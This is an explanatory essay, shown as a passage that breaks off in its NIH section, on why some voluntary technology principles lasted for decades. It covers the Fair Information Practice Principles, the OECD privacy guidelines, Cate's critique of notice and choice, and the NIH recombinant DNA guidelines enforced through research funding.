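# Why some voluntary technology principles lasted for decades and most did not

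## What soft law is and what it means for it to last

Soft law consists of rules that say what people or firms should do but that no government directly enforces. Its common forms are codes of conduct, professional guidelines, certification schemes and published principles. Governments, scientists and industries have used it for new technologies since at least the 1970s, when biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering. Many of these rules lapsed within a few years, but a handful still influence what people do half a century later.

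*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, proposed a code of five privacy principles for computerised records about people. For instance, no record system was to be secret, and people were to have a way to see and correct their own records. The committee had no power to bind anyone, but Congress built the Privacy Act of 1974 on its code. *50 years and still kicking*, published by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, identifies laws descended from the code in the European Union, Canada, Brazil, Hong Kong and Panama. Gellman (2025) finds in *Fair Information Practices* that international agreement on such principles has held since the late 1970s.

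The self-regulatory schemes that American industry set up in the late 1990s had members, budgets and, in at least one case, monitoring and a seal for websites. Gellman and Dixon (2011) reviewed the leading efforts of 1997 to 2007 in *Many Failures* and found that most of the industry organisations had disappeared. They chose which efforts counted as leading, and Dixon runs the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit critical of self-regulation. But they warn that other schemes may have vanished without a trace, so the true record is probably no better than the one they found.

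### Soft law and its neighbours

The usual definition of soft law comes from *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. He applies the term to instruments that set "substantive expectations" but are "not directly enforceable by government". Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that courts or agencies can enforce. A government may still enforce a voluntary code indirectly. For example, a consumer-protection agency can pursue a firm for deceiving the public about its own practices.

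A rule without legal force is soft law, even if its drafters wanted it enacted. The 1973 committee wanted its code to become law, with criminal penalties and civil remedies for violations, but the five principles were advice until a legislature acted.

The same text can also be soft law for some organisations and hard law for others. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, uses the example of the Cybersecurity Framework, which the US standards agency NIST issued as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave federal agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and agencies that implemented it badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure, but several states, including Ohio, have given companies that follow recognised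 standards such as this one a defence against data-breach lawsuits. Liu places executive orders and budget memos somewhere between soft and hard law because a signature can cancel them.

Technical standards, company policies and social norms are similar to soft law, and the first two overlap with it. A technical standard specifies how to build, measure or connect something. Marchant counts private standards as soft law. This makes sense for a standard about conduct, such as the one from the engineering society IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems, but less sense for one that specifies the shape of a plug. A company policy is a rule that a firm writes for itself. Marchant includes these too, among them Google's AI principles of 2018, but the firm that must obey a company policy can also repeal it, which is not true of an industry code. A social norm has no author or official text,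 so although people may punish a breach with disapproval, nobody can look up the wording or vote to amend it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars of international relations have a finer way to sort these forms. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, a paper whose authors include Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, place a rule on three dimensions:

- Obligation is the degree to which the rule legally binds those it addresses, so that others may judge their behaviour by the rules and procedures of law.
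- Precision is the degree to which it defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
- Delegation is the degree to which third parties have authority to implement and interpret the rule, resolve disputes about it and possibly make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is high on all three because it binds member states in detail and a tribunal can hear disputes about it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding and delegated little authority, though its text was moderately precise. When Abbott and colleagues reduce each dimension to "high" or "low", they put technical standards in the same row as the Final Act. The 1973 privacy code would rank lower still, because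 it had no binding force, no body to interpret it and only five short principles. The code lasted anyway, which suggests that a rule doesn't have to be strong on these dimensions to last.

An arrangement can also change on these dimensions over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties, but most of its language was general and urged action rather than requiring it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise, detailed rules but still delegated little authority.

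Abbott and colleagues deliberately define legalisation without reference to its effects. If the definition included compliance, nobody could use it to ask whether legalisation increases compliance. They also point out that a non-binding declaration may have exactly the same substantive content as a treaty. We therefore cannot tell from a rule's position on the three dimensions whether anyone will follow it, or remember it in thirty years.

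### Survival, influence and compliance

People who call a rule long-lived may mean different things. Survival means that the rule or scheme still formally exists and someone maintains it. Influence means that later laws, contracts, standards or codes still copy or cite its content. Compliance means that the people it addresses do what it requires. Staying power means influence or compliance that continues for decades, so a rule that only survives does not have it.

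A scheme can continue to exist after it has stopped doing anything. The Online Privacy Alliance, an industry group that began in 1998, still had a website in 2011, a decade after what Gellman and Dixon identify as its last substantive activity. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classed nearly 38 percent of the international economic organisations in her sample as "zombies", which continue to operate without progress toward their mandates.

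A text can also spread without changing what people do. Many websites adopted P3P, a standard format for stating privacy policies that browsers could read. A 2010 study cited by Gellman and Dixon found that large numbers of the sites using P3P's short form misrepresented their practices.

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) separates compliance with a rule from the rule's effectiveness, the degree to which it brings about the desired change in behaviour. Compliance can be high because a rule requires only what the parties already do, and Raustiala's best example is whaling. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, and compliance was nearly perfect, apart from the Soviet Union, which appears to have falsified its figures. Raustiala also argues that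 low compliance need not mean low effectiveness, since a demanding rule that many parties break may still change their behaviour more than an easy one that everybody keeps. His cases are treaties, but compliance is at least as hard to interpret for voluntary codes, because a firm that drafts its own code can promise what it already does.

Influence also doesn't show that a rule achieved its purpose. In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, Cate (2006) grants in his opening line that modern data protection law is built on those principles.

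Evidence is easier to find for some of these than for others. Anyone can check whether a scheme still has a website. Lawyers can trace influence by comparing texts, as the American Law Institute (2024) does in charts showing which privacy laws, frameworks and self-regulatory codes include which principles. Checking compliance requires audits or field studies, and Gellman and Dixon found that reviews of the early privacy codes were often not attempted, not completed or not credible. In privacy, at least, claims about influence are better supported than claims about compliance.

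### Why governments and firms use it

The most common reason for using soft law is speed. Marchant describes a "pacing problem", in which a technology develops faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for it. A voluntary code can skip formal rulemaking and change again soon after. Uncertainty is another reason, because a government that does not yet know the risks has little basis for a binding rule and may prefer to allow several approaches at once. Some problems fall outside any agency's jurisdiction, such as Marchant's AI examples of biased algorithms and technological unemployment. A voluntary code can cover these, and it can apply across national borders, which a statute generally cannot. Governments also hesitate to slow a domestic industry that faces foreign competitors. Marchant still regards soft law as second best, but says it is "often the only game in town".

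Firms also use soft law to keep hard law away. *Soft law 2.0*, an article from Arizona State University's project on soft law for AI, gives the example of video game publishers, who created a rating system to avoid government interference. But soft law includes more than industry self-regulation. The project found 634 soft law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, and governments had initiated about a third of them. More than 94 percent dated from 2015 or later, so evidence on what lasts for decades has to come from older technologies. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) compares soft law across environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences, but it focuses on why people implemented soft law rather than why it lasted.

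The standard complaint about soft law is that it works only when incentives happen to line up. In Marchant's account, the "good guys" comply, the "bad guys" do not, and some firms use a code to appear to be dealing with a problem. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, relay the criticism that token compliance tilts the market, presumably against firms that bear the cost of complying properly. Rubinstein, in *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, lists inadequate incentives among critics' objections to privacy self-regulation. Supporters largely accept the point. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), introducing a collection of articles on soft law for AI, write that agreement on broad principles is not enough without incentives to carry them out.

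Saying that a rule lasted because "the incentives were aligned" explains almost nothing, since one can always claim afterwards that incentives were aligned for the rules that lasted and not for the others. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies who gained what by complying, or what else kept the rule in use.

### Eight explanations for staying power

The following explanations are specific enough to check against cases.

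- General wording: a rule in broad terms can fit technologies that its authors never saw, and legislators can copy it. Marchant counts the same vagueness as a defect, because it makes compliance hard to measure.
- Leverage: a third party can withhold something that participants need. Leading journals, for example, require stem cell researchers to show that they follow agreed standards, as Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* describes. Insurers and grant funders can impose similar conditions.
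- Open revision: outsiders can see and contribute to changes in the rule, which keeps it abreast of the technology. Gellman and Dixon report that the standards in the early privacy programmes often went out of date quickly.
- Self-enforcement: each party gains by following the rule so long as the others follow it. Abbott and colleagues describe coordination standards in these terms.
- Legislative threat: firms comply because they expect a binding law if they do not. On this account compliance should fall when legislators lose interest.
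- Inspection with penalties: somebody checks what participants do, and a breach costs them something.
- A steward: a lasting body keeps the text, interprets it and revises it. Gray's work lends this some support, since the organisations that stayed active tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and make policy with some autonomy.
- Absorption into law: the content passes into a binding statute, regulation or contract and no longer depends on the voluntary scheme. Liu contrasts the Cybersecurity Framework with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012, whose draft statute found no sponsor in Congress. The government could press the framework on its own agencies and contractors through budgets and purchasing, but it had no such hold over companies across the whole economy.

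Some of these features conflict. An inspector needs a rule precise enough to tell when it has been broken, while a legislator in another country may find a looser one easier to copy. When a single case has several of these features, its survival does little to show which ones mattered.

Explaining a rule's influence by its absorption into law would be circular, because influence by definition includes the copying of a rule into later laws. But absorption might explain whether people keep obeying the rule afterwards and whether other legislatures adopt it.

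The safety frameworks that frontier AI companies have published since 2023 are among the newest rules that may or may not last. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it promises to do if it finds them.

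## General wording that legislators could copy in the Fair Information Practice Principles

The Fair Information Practice Principles may have lasted partly because their wording is general. They name no technology, and legislators can copy them into a statute. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives a similar explanation for its own privacy principles. In a memorandum on their revision, the OECD (2013) describes them as written in "concise, technology-neutral language" and as "remarkably adaptable". The OECD is praising its own work, but we can test the claim because the American committee that drafted the 1973 principles wrote both detailed and general rules, and Congress borrowed from both.

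### The committee of 1972 and 1973

Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, set up the committee because his department and the organisations it funded were storing more and more personal data on computers. Its members included state officials, computing executives, law professors, two state legislators, a union official and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, took over as chairman in 1973. When the members first met in spring 1972, most saw no urgent problem, and some expected better access controls to prevent any harm. They slowly changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses and read reports from similar commissions in Canada, Britain and Sweden. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle has published transcripts of six of the meetings, according to the World Privacy Forum's *New Privacy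 Resource*.

The committee at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare considered several other remedies before settling on a code. It doubted that a general right to privacy would help much, because courts decide one case at a time and few people can afford to sue over a record. An ombudsman could handle complaints, but only if people already had rights on which to base them. The strongest option was a federal agency that would license every automated system holding personal data. The committee rejected this as costly and complicated, given how many kinds of organisation used such systems, and doubted that the public would support it. The code had to be fairly general so that courts could apply it to hospitals, credit bureaus and welfare offices, and the committee called its requirements a "least common denominator".

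The code rests on five principles:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a purpose other than the one it was obtained for, unless they consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
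- Organisations that keep or use personal records must make sure the data are reliable for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

None of the five principles mentions a computer, but the committee also wrote several pages of detailed requirements that do. For example, they required each organisation to publish a yearly notice of the kinds of data it held in "computer-accessible files" and to delete out-of-date data from those files.

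Congress took much of the detail in the Privacy Act of 1974 from the committee. The committee's yearly notice had nine items, including the name of the system, the kinds of people in it, the sources of the data and the person responsible. The notice that the Act requires of federal agencies also has nine items, which cover nearly the same information. The committee wanted organisations to keep data with the "accuracy, completeness, timeliness, and pertinence" necessary for fair decisions about people, and Congress asked agencies for "accuracy, relevance, timeliness, and completeness". The committee's usable clauses therefore probably mattered at least as much to this first statute as the generality of its principles. Congress did drop the references to computers, and its definition of a record also covers paper.

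Most of the Act's duties apply only to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number. A database that staff search by place or date may fall outside this definition. The World Privacy Forum's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* calls the idea outdated and links it to file cabinets and mainframe computers. This supports the view that general wording helped the principles last, since the clause that no longer fits is the one tied to 1970s record-keeping. But the Act is still in force with the old term, so dated wording does not necessarily end a rule once it is law.

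### Why the OECD wanted common principles

By 1980 nine OECD countries had passed privacy laws and five more had drafted bills. Governments feared that differences between these laws would interrupt the flow of data across borders, which banks and insurers in particular relied on. They also worried that companies would move data to places where they could escape regulation. In 1978 the OECD asked a group of government experts, chaired by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, to draft common rules. These became the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980).

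The Guidelines were only a recommendation, but they gave governments a practical reason to adopt the principles. Under paragraph 17, a member country should not restrict the flow of data to another member unless the other country "does not yet substantially observe these Guidelines" or a company could use the transfer to get around the sending country's law. A country that put the principles into its law therefore had a better claim to receive data from other members.

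The eight principles cover the content of the American five and go further in several places:

- Collection limitation: organisations should limit what personal data they collect, and should obtain it by lawful and fair means. The American committee had declined to say when an organisation should create a data system at all, and doubted that anyone could write criteria for it.
- Purpose specification: an organisation should state its purpose no later than when it collects the data.
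- Data quality: the data should be relevant to that purpose as well as accurate.
- Individual participation: someone who asks to see their data and meets a refusal should get reasons, and should be able to challenge it.
- Accountability: a "data controller", the party that decides what the data are for, should answer for following the other principles. The committee had included a similar duty in its detailed requirements, but not in the five principles.

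The use limitation, security and openness principles are closer to the American text.

Most of the ideas in the OECD text were already in national laws. Its memorandum lists ideas that these laws shared, including limits on collection, use for stated purposes, rights to see and correct data, and a responsible party. The text was general partly because it stated what several statutes had in common. This complicates the explanation that the principles lasted because legislators could copy their general wording, since legislators had adopted much of the content before the OECD put it in general terms.

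The OECD reviewed the Guidelines from 2010 to 2013 and left the eight principles unchanged. Its expert group, led by Canada's privacy commissioner Jennifer Stoddart, thought the balance they struck "remains generally sound". The changes mostly concerned how to carry out the principles. Data controllers should now run a privacy management programme suited to the scale and sensitivity of their work, and should notify the authorities of significant security breaches. Governments should set up enforcement authorities with enough expertise and resources. The revised text also allows data to flow to a country that does not follow the Guidelines if the data controller provides sufficient safeguards. The OECD could keep the old principles partly because it put the new detail elsewhere in the document. It now presents the Guidelines as its contribution to a "global minimum standard" for privacy.

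### Limits on secondary use in four texts

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Suppose a woman gives her address to a benefits office to claim a payment, and the office later wants to pass it to a state tax office. All four main texts limit such uses, but they differ over who decides whether a new use is acceptable.

The 1973 committee's detailed requirement ruled out any use of a person's data beyond the stated purposes "as reasonably understood by the individual", unless that person had explicitly given informed consent. An organisation that later widened its purposes had to revise its public notice and get the consent of everyone already in its files. Only a statute could create an exception, and only for a clearly paramount interest of society.

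Congress kept the consent requirement in the Privacy Act but weakened it. The Act forbids an agency to disclose a record without the person's written consent, but lists exceptions. Agency employees may use a record if they need it for their duties. An agency may also disclose a record for a "routine use", defined as a use for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The benefits office could therefore send the address to the tax office without asking the woman, if it judged the purposes compatible and had published this as a routine use. It would have to announce a new routine use at least 30 days ahead and invite comments. The committee had warned that its code would fail if organisations could decide for themselves how far to follow it.

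Privacy advocates think this is roughly what happened. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes agencies exploiting routine uses to get around the limits on sharing. The World Privacy Forum likewise concludes that the compatibility standard did not effectively limit disclosures. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) views routine uses more favourably. It calls them a "policy escape valve" for cases where consent will not work, and points out that a published routine use also limits what an agency may legally do.

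Courts are still deciding how far these exceptions reach. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that President Trump had created, sought access to Social Security records. Unions and a retirees' group sued, partly under the Privacy Act, and the main dispute was whether the team needed the records for its duties. A federal judge in Maryland restricted the team's access in April, and the Supreme Court suspended her order in June while the case continued.

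The OECD Guidelines extended the limit to private companies and to use inside an organisation. Paragraph 9 lets an organisation use data only for its stated purposes or for others "not incompatible with those purposes", and requires it to specify each change of purpose. Paragraph 10 requires the person's consent or "the authority of law" for any other use. This is looser than the committee's version, because a new use can be compatible with the old purpose even if the woman at the benefits office never expected it. The exception for legal authority is also very open, since a legislature can authorise any use.

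The European Union then made this wording binding. Its 1995 data protection directive, in the summary Cate quotes, allowed an organisation to use data for a further purpose only if that was "not incompatible" with the original one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, has the same test in Article 5. Article 6 adds factors for the organisation to weigh, such as the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the person. The preamble also mentions people's reasonable expectations, which is close to the American committee's 1973 test. National regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the basic principles.

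The words "not incompatible" passed from a 1980 recommendation into a regulation that companies across Europe must obey, which is good evidence of influence. But the general wording did not create the same rule in every text. "Compatible" leaves room for judgement, and the rule's effect depends heavily on whether the organisation that wants the data makes that judgement alone or under a regulator's supervision.

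### Cate's case that the principles failed

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks the original principles were sound but that lawmakers made them much narrower. The early texts combined duties that a person could not waive, such as keeping data accurate, with rights that depended on a person's choice. From the 1990s, lawmakers concentrated on rules for telling people about data collection and asking them to agree to it.

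The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, is his main example. In *Fair Information Practice Principles*, part of a 1998 report to Congress, the FTC named five principles that it found in all the leading codes: notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. It called notice the most fundamental. It replaced the limit on secondary use with consumer choice, so a company could use data for a new purpose if it let customers refuse. It left out the limit on collection. The FTC wrote that a code without enforcement is "merely suggestive rather than prescriptive", but in 2000 it cut enforcement from the list.

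The FTC's fourth principle in 1998 was that data be "accurate and secure", so Cate overstates the loss when he writes that the duty to keep data accurate is completely missing from the Commission's list. His point about purpose is stronger. A company that disclosed an unfair or unrelated use in its notice satisfied the Commission's version but might not have satisfied the OECD's.

His evidence that notice and choice do not work comes mostly from the United States:

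- About 0.3 percent of Yahoo's users read its privacy policy in 2002. The figure rose to only 1 percent when the company changed the policy and the press made a scandal of it.
- Under a 1999 law on financial privacy, banks and other firms had sent out around two billion notices by July 2001. By mid-August fewer than 5 percent of consumers had opted out of having their data shared.
- In a survey that September, 35 percent of respondents could not recall receiving such a notice, though the average American had received a dozen or more.
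- In a 1997 trial, the telephone company U.S. West tried to ring residential customers for permission to use their calling records. It never got the request to 55 percent of them.

The survey makes it harder to read a low opt-out rate as a sign that people did not mind, since people who never saw the notice could not have made a choice. The U.S. West trial is also hard to interpret, because 72 percent of customers agreed when they had phoned the company themselves and staff asked at the end of the call. How a company asks seems to matter a great deal, so a high consent rate may be weak evidence of what people want. Cate gives the example of a bank that had no trouble obtaining consent in Europe because it printed the consent clause above the signature line on its account-opening form.

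Much of this evidence comes from companies that opposed stricter consent rules, and by 2009 Cate was advising a policy centre at a law firm. But the companies' interest does not account for the survey's results, and scholars who want stronger privacy law also think notice and choice work badly. In comments to a federal agency, Skinner-Thompson, Strandburg and Waldman (2018) call the approach "largely ineffective".

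These critics disagree about the remedy. Cate would have the law forbid uses of data that are always harmful, leave harmless uses alone, and require consent only for sensitive cases in between. Organisations would pay for harm they caused negligently or deliberately. He defines tangible harm as damage to persons or property, so a company that built a secret file on someone without causing provable loss might owe nothing. Skinner-Thompson and colleagues would instead restore a fuller set of principles, with examples of how to make each one effective. *Protecting Privacy Differently* (2018) goes further than either. Its thesis is that notice and consent underlie all versions of the principles, including the GDPR, and that privacy protection needs a radical change of direction.

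The 1973 report partly supports that last view. The committee wrote that its idea of privacy could not settle in advance which data an organisation may record and use, and it offered procedures for people to take part in that decision. The code allowed secondary use with consent, so the FTC exaggerated a feature that was there from the start. But even with consent, an organisation had to keep its data reliable and disclose that its records existed, and these are the duties Cate wants restored.

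### Where the law enforced the content

Cate's evidence shows that one way of applying the principles failed, but defenders can reply that the content survived where the law enforced it. American websites did not have to publish a privacy policy in the 1990s, but the FTC could prosecute a company that published one and broke it. Companies therefore had a legal reason to write careful notices and no comparable reason to limit what they did with the data. On this reading, notice became the main part of American practice because it was the part the FTC enforced.

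In 1995 the Canadian Standards Association, a private standards body, adopted a voluntary code of ten principles modelled on the OECD's, and companies could have auditors certify that they followed it. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* (1997, since updated) records that Canada turned this code into a statute that took effect in 2001 and covered commercial activity generally from 2004. Canadian companies could then no longer choose to leave out the limit on secondary use, though the statute's existence does not prove that they obeyed it. American trade associations had also written codes based on the principles, but in the Clearinghouse's opinion their members had not built the strongest ones, such as the limit on secondary use, into their daily practice. This is an advocacy group's judgement, not a measurement.

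The law can also enforce such limits without relying on consent. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows American credit bureaus to supply reports only for listed purposes, such as decisions about loans and jobs. Cate offers the act as an imperfect model, so he agrees with defenders of the principles more than his chapter's title suggests. Some recent state laws take a similar approach. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, allows companies to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a product or service the consumer requested. A company cannot comply just by describing its practices in a notice.

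The Privacy Act is the main difficulty for this reply, because it has had legal force for half a century and critics still consider its limit on secondary use the weakest part. The Act's remedies may partly explain this weakness. The 1973 committee wanted to allow punitive damages and class actions, but under the Act, someone harmed by an improper disclosure can recover damages only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. A statutory duty needs a definite test and a usable remedy, and a general word like "compatible" provides neither.

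### Did the wording do the work?

General wording alone does not explain why the principles lasted, because many other codes with general wording did not. The industry privacy programmes of the late 1990s used broad terms, and most of them disappeared. The Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also avoided naming particular technologies and was meant for legislators to use, but Congress never enacted it. In *Privacy rights violated again*, Cate predicted that it would probably fail because it gave the power of consent to people who could not use it effectively. That objection concerns how the plan would work once enacted, and does not explain why Congress did not enact it.

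The 1973 committee wanted a law covering all automated personal data systems, public and private, but Congress passed one that applied only to federal agencies, which it already controlled. The 2012 proposal was aimed at private companies, over which, Liu argues, the government had no such control. This difference in control may explain the different outcomes better than anything in the wording.

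Timing also mattered. Sweden enacted a data protection law in 1973 that contained many of the same ideas, so the American committee's wording cannot have caused it. The Swedish, Canadian and American inquiries reported within about two years of each other. All three were responding to the spread of computers in large organisations that kept records on people, and legislators in several countries wanted a text at the time. They might not have adopted even a better-worded code in 1965, and one published in 1990 might have come too late.

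Early adoption then made later adoption more likely. Once a number of countries had similar laws, a country with very different rules risked losing access to data from the others. The EU raised that risk in 1995, when it told its members to block transfers to countries without "adequate" protection. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum deliberately based its 2004 privacy framework on the OECD's text because it wanted data to keep moving between countries. These governments would have had reasons to copy the established principles even if someone had offered better ones.

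General wording probably made the principles easier to adopt, but early laws and the need to exchange data gave governments the reason to adopt them. Cate, the principles' best-known critic, thinks the OECD's version was widely adopted partly because its purposes and language were broad. The kind of licensing agency that the 1973 committee rejected would have been hard to copy in a country with different courts and agencies, whereas a principle could fit into almost any legal system. But the same breadth let the FTC keep the principles' name while dropping much of their content.

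## Research funding and regular revision in the recombinant DNA guidelines

The recombinant DNA rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 have lasted half a century. For several years NIH amended them about every three months, whereas the OECD's eight privacy principles went more than thirty years without a change. Two of the eight explanations, leverage and open revision, might account for the NIH rules' survival. NIH is a major funder of biomedical research and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its rules. Outsiders could also propose changes, so NIH could loosen or tighten the rules as evidence about the risks accumulated.

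Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They typically cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, insert a gene from another species, and return the loop to a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972, and within a decade companies were using it to make human insulin. When this work began, nobody knew whether an altered bacterium could cause disease if it escaped the laboratory.

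### From the 1974 letter to Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy from that call. Donald Fredrickson issued the 1976 rules as director of NIH, so he knew the events well but was also defending his own record.

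By 1973 the technique had become much easier, and scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy put Berg in charge of a small committee, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked for an international meeting, and for NIH, the scientists' main funder, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines.

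According to Fredrickson, researchers stopped the experiments although nobody had threatened their grants. This is some evidence against the leverage explanation, but the pause lasted only about seven months and the field was tiny. An earlier voluntary arrangement had worked less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, worried about some hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted from him, and NIH agreed to share such material only with outside scientists who signed a memorandum on precautions. Fredrickson records in a footnote that a number of them did not follow it. The NIH committee that approved the arrangement had authority only over NIH's own laboratories.

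About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed on most questions, including how dangerous the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up controlling the research. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the panel warned the scientists that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if the scientists did not act carefully.

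The organisers wrote a statement overnight. By noon the next day the participants had approved it with four or five votes against, including one from a scientist who objected that he had not seen the final wording. Most experiments could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the conference expected these estimates to be intuitive at first and to improve with knowledge, so it anticipated revision from the beginning. The NIH advisory committee met for the first time the day after the vote and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

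### Containment in the 1976 Guidelines

The committee took until December 1975 to agree on a full draft. In February 1976, Fredrickson presented it at a public meeting that included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and he sent some of their questions back to the committee. He released the final Guidelines on 23 June. They banned some experiments and the deliberate release of altered organisms. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* states that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

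For permitted experiments, the Guidelines set two kinds of containment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes its four levels:

- P1 is an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 adds further practices and equipment, above all safety cabinets for certain operations.
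- P3 requires air to flow into the whole laboratory, as though the room were a giant hood.
- P4 confines all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them.

Biological containment uses organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 meant the standard strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the new DNA. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or making it sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut. They then had to send NIH data on how well it survived and get the advisory committee's approval.

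Suppose a university biologist in 1976 wanted to study mouse genes by cutting up all the DNA in a mouse cell and putting the fragments into *E. coli*. Scientists called this a "shotgun" experiment because nobody knew in advance which genes a given bacterium would receive, and one might receive a hidden tumour virus. The Guidelines, reprinted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), did not ban the experiment. For DNA from mammals other than primates, they required a laboratory with inward airflow (P3) and an approved weakened strain of *E. coli* (EK2), and the university's biosafety committee would oversee the work. DNA from an adult monkey was more likely to contain something that could infect people, so the experiment had to move up one level on either scale. The biologist could use either a more expensive P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain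 or a P3 laboratory with a safer EK3 strain.

These levels were precise enough for a committee to check. A committee could not have checked the privacy principles in the same way, because two honest officials could disagree about whether a use of data was "compatible". But precise rules also go out of date faster, and the 1976 levels were based on very little evidence. NIH conceded in its impact statement that confidence in them depended "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

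### How grants made the rules binding

NIH made following the Guidelines a condition of its funding. They were not a regulation, and NIH could not fine or prosecute anyone for breaking them. According to NIH (1976), they applied to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors from the day of their release. Other federal agencies that funded recombinant DNA research, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, then adopted them. Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that even though no law had created the Guidelines, an agency could enforce them against researchers who received federal funds.

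The NIH rules also came to cover research that NIH did not fund. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) required an institution that received any NIH support for recombinant DNA research to follow the rules in all such research, whoever funded it. A violation in a company-funded project could therefore put other researchers' NIH funding at risk. This gave universities a reason to monitor their own laboratories, which NIH was too far away to do itself.

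NIH's leverage as a funder overlaps here with absorption into law, since a grant condition binds the university that signs the agreement. But NIH could add the condition, and later change the rules, without asking Congress.

### Companies, cities and Congress

The 1976 Guidelines did not cover private companies. NIH still wanted to influence companies, and gave this as one reason for issuing the rules before it had finished its environmental review. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy asked President Ford in a July 1976 letter to explore every way of getting the whole research community to follow the rules. In 1977, a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year and more than 100 witnesses testified, but none of the bills reached the floor of either chamber.

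Some state and local governments made the NIH Guidelines legally binding. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the matter. The council then allowed the research under the Guidelines, with a few additions. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also made the Guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland.

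Elsewhere, companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines. In January 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance, which let companies register their experiments, ask for advice on the rules and have new strains of bacteria certified. NIH promised to protect trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees, Talbot reports. The 1978 rules required anyone bound by them to get NIH's permission before growing more than 10 litres of altered bacteria at a time. Companies complying voluntarily also asked for this permission, and NIH approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

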